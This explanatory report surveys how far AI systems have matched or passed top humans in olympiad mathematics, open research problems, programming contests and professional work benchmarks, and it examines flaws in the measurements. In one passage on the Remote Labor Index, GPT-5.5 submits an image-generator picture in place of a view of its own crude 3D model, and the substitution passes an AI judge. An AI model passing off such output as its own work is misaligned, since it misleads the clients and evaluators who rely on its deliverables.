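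Stanford HAI reports that Gemini Deep Think, a Google model, scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's time limit, enough for a gold medal. It also reports that in March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test with 180 clock face designs, read clocks correctly only about half the time, compared with about 90% for people. People's errors were typically three minutes, while the models' were typically one to three hours. The two results come from different models, so they don't show that one system is both good at olympiad mathematics and bad at reading clocks, but no model in Stanford's comparison came close to people at reading clocks.

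In a study described by Stanford HAI, Fu and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The model improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on dials with unusual features. When it mistook the hour hand for the minute hand, it also got worse at judging which way the hands pointed.

Uneven ability matters more for a claim about a whole job than for a narrow one, because an average across benchmarks can hide a failure at one of the job's tasks. A narrow claim, such as that a program proves theorems better than any mathematician, can be true even if the program can't read a clock.

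### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a different measure, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour, regardless of how long the model itself works.

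METR had software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times in all, and combined the times of the successful attempts. It then ran each model on the same tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's original curve has this form, where p is the chance of success and t is the human time:

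ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, which makes the left side zero. If α is 6, β is 1 and t is in minutes, then log₂ t is 6 and the horizon is 64 minutes. The model succeeds on 27% of tasks that take people twice that long and 73% of tasks that take them half that long. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and a brilliant program counts the same as a barely adequate one if both pass. METR times competent engineers and does not try to find the best in the world. If the best engineers worked twice as fast, a horizon of 16 hours would shrink to eight hours of their time. The doubling rate would stay the same, so the method is better suited to tracking progress than to showing when AI passes the best people.

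Equal multiples can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to mathematical programming puzzles, cautions that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and the kind of task.

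By 2026 the best models had become too good for METR's tasks to measure them well. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was still too few. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, is longer than any task METR has tested. The estimate then depends on how far the curve extends past the data and on its slope, β. If a model succeeds at 80% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is about 42 hours with β equal to 1 and about 109 hours with β equal to 0.5.

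Errors in the human times make the comparison further unreliable. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any figure from zero to 60%. METR also added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the chart, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The original series ended in May with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

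METR returned to the subject on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account from The Information, a technology news site, that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

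These tasks still have clear instructions and a result that someone can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. He concludes that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. At an 80% success rate, he writes, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. This is one commentator's reading, and people may give AI their messiest problems, which would exaggerate the gap. But some gap is to be expected, because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark.

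Some of METR's November tests called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

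## Has AI passed the best mathematicians and programmers?

Mathematics and programming are natural subjects for AI to reach the top in first, because computers can check many of the answers and developers can therefore train on them. But people excel at mathematics in different ways. Olympiad winners quickly solve problems whose answers the organisers already know. Researchers spend months or years on problems that nobody has solved. A few mathematicians have their greatest influence by seeing which problems would open up a subject. A system could be the best in the world at one of these and poor at another.

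### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

In 2024, two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal code, and the programs took up to three days on a single problem. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two outside mathematicians marked the work: Timothy Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the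 problems.

A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold, and OpenAI reported the same score for its model. Both models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its model's proofs. Five students scored 42, so the best contestants were still ahead.

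In 2026 companies claimed perfect scores of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. A claimed 42 is reliable if the olympiad's coordinators marked it, but less so if the company chose the markers, because one marker might give a proof with a small gap seven points and another might give it five. Even an official 42 would show only a tie with the seven students, because 42 is the maximum. The contestants are also teenagers, so the result puts AI level with the world's best school-age problem-solvers on problems that take an hour or two. It doesn't show how AI compares with adult researchers.

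### FrontierMath and the meaning of "saturated"

Epoch AI's FrontierMath uses harder problems. Each has a definite answer, often a large number, so a computer can check it and a lucky guess is unlikely. Research mathematicians wrote the 50 problems of Tier 4, the hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them.

In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of all its problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set in September. The best model of 2025 scored about 5% on the original Tier 4, where wrong official answers could have caused correct solutions to be marked wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, that model would have solved about 9% of the rest (0.05 / 0.58), so the corrections explain little of the rise.

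Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can no longer show whether a newer model is better than an older one. Saturation does not mean that a model would get everything right on every run, or could solve any problem of similar difficulty. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, although Epoch said the company had agreed not to train on them.

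The human teams that together solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems averaged only 19% each. They competed before Tier 4 existed, so their problems were easier, and nobody has a comparable human score for Tier 4. Every Tier 4 problem has been solved by at least one person, its author, who knew the field and could take as long as they liked. Astra has probably passed any single mathematician on breadth, since few people could attempt more than a handful of these problems. It has caught up with the authors as a group on questions they had already answered.

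### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no known answer for a system to match. It may be false as stated, or impossible to solve with present methods. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many still open, and they have become a common test for AI.

The first big claim that AI had solved open Erdős problems came in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. As eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts, the model had searched the literature and found solutions that other people had already published, which was useful but not a discovery.

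In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had conjectured that among n points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Outside mathematicians checked the disproof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI described the problem as the first prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics that AI had solved without human help.

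AI systems have not solved most Erdős problems. Epoch put 68 open ones into a separate FrontierMath set, and AI systems solved two of them (3%) within the fixed budget, or five (7%) if every reported attempt counts. Epoch's Tier 4, by contrast, had run out of problems. Its questions were chosen by people who knew how to answer them, while the Erdős problems are on the list because people had failed to answer them.

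### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. One is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so such a "blowup" would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

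On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a blowup can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found it:

1. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set groups of agents, copies of an unreleased model that could run code and exchange messages, to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems.
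2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid.
3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas from one group to another.
4. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

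The Clay Institute's rules allow four kinds of solution, two proving that smooth flows last forever and two showing that they can break down. A proof of breakdown may include an outside force pushing on the fluid, and OpenAI's does. It therefore meets the terms of the problem but does not settle what happens without such a force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. It considers a solution only after the work has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

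The check in Lean is the main reason for confidence, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI has suggested its models may have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is proved, but no computer has checked the proof in the paper.

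Specialists had worked on this question for about 90 years, so on this one problem the agents succeeded where the best people had not. The two sides had very different resources. OpenAI's researchers estimated that the effort cost millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, and no human team has ever had 10,000 members. Human specialists were also close behind. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released AI-assisted results on the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the pair kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release.

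On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release, so other mathematicians could not yet fully check the claim.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt and took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That is far less computing than was used by the swarm that worked on Navier–Stokes.

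According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching through many cases, and most of the others proved or disproved a general statement. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the statements in the Lean code matched the original problems. This matters because Lean certifies only the statement as entered, and a slightly wrong version of a hard problem can be easy.

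OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error broke the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. The company also repaired 14 others. These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but that is a minimum, since errors are found only in work that someone has checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in Lean and number theory, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

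Other mathematicians disagreed about the quality of the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors, and he worries most about those without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release had begun a new era, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it at once as a journal editor.

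The 372 families amount to about 9% of the problems posed, and the claimed full solutions to about 6%. These success rates are low, but hardly any mathematician solves dozens of open problems in a career, let alone in every branch of the subject. The varying difficulty of open problems is a better reason for caution than the failure rate. A problem may be open because a century of brilliant people failed to solve it, or because one person mentioned it in a paper and nobody tried. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed, which would help show what sort of problem it can solve.

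### The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

There is no such doubt about the Riemann hypothesis. Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many lie below a given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about a related function. If the rule is true, the actual count stays as close to the estimate as possible. Generations of leading mathematicians tried to prove the rule.

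In August 2026, AI had not yet passed the best mathematicians and programmers. Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported only that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, along with 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematics library certified the statement and the proof after running several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

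This is better confirmation than most of OpenAI's results have had, but nobody understands the proof. Claude's explanation in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to release it. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

Alpöge's part complicates any claim that AI alone has passed the best mathematicians, because the evidence shows that he and Claude together did what no mathematician had done alone. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he cannot yet explain. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that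 Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* singles out this result among recent ones as one that seems to have required its human guide's expertise.

A mathematician working without AI may have been close to a solution. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, who works independently in Rome, released an incomplete proof after almost 12 years' work. Conrad, his former supervisor, thought it was credible and had no major gaps. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that others using AI have since found possible problems in it, so it doesn't yet count as a rival solution.

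OpenAI also claimed to have solved part of another prize problem, about Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. On 10 November, five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted its proof of the first part, but the proof does not help with the second. It extends work that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University did in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, as believing that ten people like Balaban would have finished the first part by the 1990s. On that view, AI supplied labour that the field had lacked. Witten guesses that a proof of the second part, which has no such earlier work to build on, is still far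 off.

### Programming contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest gives teams of three students one computer and five hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. A program scores only if it passes every hidden test. At the 2025 World Finals in Baku, the best human team solved 11 of the 12 problems and OpenAI's system solved all 12. GPT-5 produced 11 of the accepted solutions, and an unreleased model solved the hardest problem after several failed submissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no human team solved.

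Both companies' systems therefore rank with the best student teams, and OpenAI's would have won. However, each student team shared one computer, while the models ran in a data centre. As at the olympiad, many of the best people were not competing, because the contest excludes experienced professional programmers.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Tokyo in July 2025, came closer to testing AI against the best adults. The heuristic final of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites the top performers from the previous year's contests. They have ten hours to work on a single problem with no known perfect answer, such as planning efficient routes for a group of robots. Every valid program earns points, and better solutions earn more. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee, won with about 9.5% more points than OpenAI's system, which finished second.

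The difference in format may help explain the difference in results. In the student contest, a solution is right or wrong, and most problems call for a known technique or a clever combination of several. In a heuristic contest, contestants have to decide which of many imperfect approaches is worth another two hours. But AI may no longer be at a disadvantage there. In January 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its agent had finished first among 804 entrants in an AtCoder heuristic contest the month before. That was a four-hour online round open to anyone, so it does not show that the agent would have beaten invited finalists over ten hours.

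On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption in computer science about how fast any program can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could work out what it implies. If the disproof holds, some tasks that programmers believed could only be done very slowly may have faster solutions, though a disproof doesn't have to provide a fast program that anyone can use.

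### Who chooses the problems

In timed contests, AI has clearly matched or beaten the best students under contest rules, and the best adult programmers were only narrowly ahead in 2025. AI has also gone further than any mathematician on several questions posed by other people, with a great deal of human guidance in the Riemann case and much less in most of the 372 families.

There is very little evidence about how well AI chooses problems. People chose the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems long before AI existed, and OpenAI's researchers decided when to abandon the other prize problems for Navier–Stokes. Some mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the 4,000 problems, because a few were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have asked them. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. Even if the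 mathematicians are right, an obscure question that nobody had asked could reflect originality or poor taste.

Mathematicians also value building theories, which are sets of new concepts that make a class of problems understandable. For example, nobody could subtract three from two until someone invented negative numbers. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis combined many ideas that people had tried separately, while Claude's proof seemed to have completely different ingredients. James Maynard, also of Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual advance and how much came from existing techniques. It may take years to find out, because someone first has to extract the ideas from 17 million lines of code.

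Anthropic (2026) argued in February that tests of AI will have to shift from solving problems to choosing them. Such a test is hard to build because it takes so long to find out whether a choice was good. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians worked on them for more than a century, so nobody could have judged in 1901 how well he had chosen.

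## How does AI compare with experienced professionals at their own work?

Studies that compare AI with professionals mostly depend on human judges, since no computer can check a legal memo the way Lean checks a proof. These studies are expensive and therefore few, and their results vary widely. In February 2026, the best AI system matched or beat the professional in 74% of comparisons on one benchmark and 4% on another.

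### GDPval: office tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it includes the occupations that earn the most in total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Together, the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

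People from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. They needed at least four years of experience and a record of promotion or recognition, and on average they had worked for 14 years. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quotation. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim. OpenAI scored the models on 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. On average, each of these 220 tasks takes a professional nearly seven hours, which costs $361 at median wages.

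Other experts in the same occupation then saw the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgments per model.

The best model in 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The professional therefore won outright in 52.4% of comparisons, so the model was slightly below parity even if there were no ties. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 39%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, reached 12.5%. OpenAI ran the test and ranked a rival's model first, which suggests it did not rig the test in its own favour.

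The experts could not always judge blind, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude did best on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, so the models' ranking depended partly on how much the experts cared about appearance. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. Inconsistent judging pushes win rates towards the middle, which makes the worse side look better than it is.

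*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), reports that the top score by February 2026 was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the model scored 0.67, a lead of about 120 Elo points over the professionals. The model clearly beat experienced professionals as a group, but nobody ranked them or published their individual results, so the score doesn't show whether the best ones still outperformed the model.

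Newer models have been ranked against each other, but there is no comparable figure for humans. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares the models' work and no human work is included. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons. Astra took about 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Astra solved the last FrontierMath problem but was slightly worse than Sol at office work, perhaps because it stopped too early.

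### What checking the work costs

A model that finishes in minutes still leaves someone to read the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time a professional would need if she tried the model first, reviewed its work, and did the task herself whenever that work was not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

A professional takes 404 minutes to do a task by hand. GPT-5 takes four or five minutes, reviewing its work takes 109 minutes, and the work has a 39% chance of being good enough. If she tries GPT-5 first and does the task by hand when its work isn't good enough, she takes about 360 minutes on average. She therefore works 1.12 times as fast as she would alone, although the model by itself is 90 times as fast. With GPT-4o she would lose time, because she would review its work and then discard most of it.

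On these figures, a model saves time only if its work is good enough more than about 28% of the time. If w were 0.6, GPT-5.2 Pro's share of outright wins, and the other numbers stayed the same, she would work about one and a half times as fast, a modest gain from a model that usually does the job better than she does. The formula may understate the gain because it assumes that she starts from scratch after a poor attempt, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes she fails to notice.

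To see how serious the mistakes were, OpenAI asked more experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to professionals. They rated nearly half of its attempts as usable but weaker than the professional's, and 23% as better. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning work that insults a customer, gives a wrong diagnosis or recommends fraud. Those catastrophic failures were less than 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. Professionals make dangerous mistakes too, so it would be more useful to compare this figure with their rate.

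### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built a test from freelance projects that clients had paid for. For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they bought the finished projects from freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork, together with the brief and the files needed to do the work. The 240 projects include 3D product models, architectural drawings, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. The average project had taken the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the median was 11.5 hours and $200.

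The freelancers had worked with their usual tools. They were experienced, averaging 89 earlier jobs and 2,341 hours on Upwork. But the projects paid about $22 an hour, compared with about $54 an hour for the work in GDPval, so probably few of them are among the best in the world.

Three judges compared each AI attempt with the freelancer's work and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. They knew which piece was the freelancer's, and they spent about 11 minutes on each. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, so it counts both wins and ties. The judges agreed 94% of the time, but almost every attempt failed, and two judges who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree about as often.

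At the launch in October 2025, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, passed 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, out of $143,991 for all the projects. Across all the systems, the judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI work, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or empty files in 18%. One system produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound editing, logos and other images, reports, and code for interactive charts.

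The rate then rose quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Fable 5, a slightly earlier figure based on the 218 projects that judges had scored by then.

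More time and better tools explain some of the increase, but not most of it. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. The developers set a budget of $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had the longer time limit and the extra software, and it passed on only about 4% of projects.

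To save money, the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which it tuned on older models. The AI judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' figure. For one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems are still poor at using that kind of software. But the AI judge ranked the models in the right order, so Artificial Analysis's ranking may be sound even though it came from an AI judge.

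GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give such different results mainly because they sample different kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results judges could see or hear in a web browser, so it leans towards design, video and sound, while most GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet. Current models write much better than they draw. Task length does not seem to explain the gap, because although models did worse on longer GDPval tasks, their success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects did not fall as the human time rose. An average over all computer work would probably lie between the two scores, depending on how much of each kind it included.

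### Diagnosis, one question at a time

Medical tests for AI used to hand over the whole case at once, with the important findings already picked out, and ask for the diagnosis. A doctor has to find out what is important. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a preprint from Microsoft, presents a test that comes closer to this. It uses 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published, and it works as follows:

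1. The doctor or AI system reads a short opening description of the patient.
2. It asks questions or orders tests. A program called the Gatekeeper, which has the full case, answers them. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never did, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because a refusal would give away that the test was unimportant.
3. Every decision adds to a bill, so ordering every possible test is a poor strategy.
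4. The doctor or system commits to a diagnosis, and another program, the Judge, compares it with the published one. Doctors had checked that the Judge's marking was sound.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to play a panel of doctors with different roles, who together decide what to ask next and when to stop. In results that Microsoft's researchers published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 journal cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On another 325 cases, from emergency departments, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported for Fox Business that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That is true of the journal cases, where the ratio is 2.3, but not of the emergency cases, where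 it is 1.7.

The human scores are less stable than the system's. In the 2025 preprint, 21 generalists from the United States and Britain got 20% of the journal cases right, while the system got about 80%. Unlike most doctors today, the generalists worked without search engines or AI.

Generalists also don't represent the best diagnosticians on these cases. Family doctors are skilled at recognising common illnesses and knowing when to refer a patient, but the journal prints cases because they are rare or misleading. In a hospital, a patient like this would see a specialist in infections, rheumatic disease or whatever the first tests pointed to, and often several specialists. Doctors did eventually reach the published diagnoses. The generalists scored higher on the emergency cases, which fits this explanation because those cases are closer to their ordinary work.

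No single specialist could handle all 304 journal cases, because a heart specialist, for example, would lack the expertise for most of them. MAI-DxO probably has greater breadth than any individual doctor. It is unclear whether it also outperforms specialists on cases in their own fields. A fair test would compare it with a panel of specialists who could look things up.

The journal cases are also unrepresentative, because every patient had a condition notable enough to publish. A system that always suspects a rare disease would do well on them, but in an ordinary clinic it would send healthy people for biopsies. The models may also have been trained on some of the published cases.

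### Twelve accountants and a month-end close

On 1 October 2026, Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to create tests and training data for AI developers, published an experiment with 12 licensed accountants (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). They had an average of five and a half years' experience, and Mercor calls them junior. Each worked without AI on four scenarios of a month-end close, which means completing a company's accounts for the month. They had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and hand in a table of results, which Mercor scored against a list of criteria.

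The accountants averaged about 37%. Their attempts ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in less than ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models scored below the accountants' average. OpenAI's o3 passed that average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69% that summer.

Unusually, AI beat the best person in this study. But the best of 12 junior accountants is typically at only about the 92nd percentile of junior accountants generally. Twenty perfect attempts are also weaker evidence of perfection than they seem, because a model that got everything right 86% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing so 20 times in a row.

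The tasks were simplified versions of the ones in Mercor's accounting benchmark. On the full versions, Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the best model, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks completely right, even with eight tries at each. A later, undated leaderboard, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, has Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%. So a model that does simplified accounts perfectly may still leave out more than a quarter of what the full task requires. Mercor gives no human score for the full versions, and some of them may be too large for one person to finish alone.

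Both the tasks and the scoring were hard on the accountants. Mercor's experts had originally written the tasks to defeat AI models and filled them with realistic traps, so one overlooked number could ruin several later answers. They expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and had never seen the company before, whereas someone in her third year of closing the same books would know where the awkward invoices are. The remaining work was mostly searching files and following detailed instructions, which Barton himself says are the models' strongest skills.

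The published cost figures do not agree. Mercor's search-engine summary of the study describes AI as 10 times cheaper, but its chart gives a cost per criterion met of $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for the accountants, 49 times as much. The larger figure counts only the criteria that people got right, so it reflects their errors as well as their slower work. If the accountants met 37% of the criteria, their cost of attempting a task was about 18 times Claude's. All three figures favour AI by a wide margin, but only the last compares the price of people's time with the price of a machine doing the same job.

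Mercor benefits from attention to its benchmarks, and a result this dramatic attracts it. Barton writes that the company considered not publishing the result because people might misread it, and he says plainly that it doesn't show accountants can be replaced. An independent replication with senior accountants working on books they know would be more informative than these reassurances.

### Legal research and advertisements

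*The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025, in Fortune) describes a test in which Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, gave legal research questions to lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialised legal programs. The lawyers could use digital search tools, so this was closer to real working conditions than the test of doctors. The scores combined accuracy, the authority of the sources and whether the answer suited its purpose. The lawyers' median score was 69%, compared with 74% for ChatGPT and 78% for Counsel Stack, the best of the legal programs.

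A lead of nine points over the median is small enough that some of the lawyers may well have beaten every program, but Kahn gives no individual scores. Critics complained that Vals AI had left out the best-known legal products, such as Harvey, and had tested only one general-purpose chatbot. If anything, these omissions strengthen the result, since better programs could only have widened the lead.

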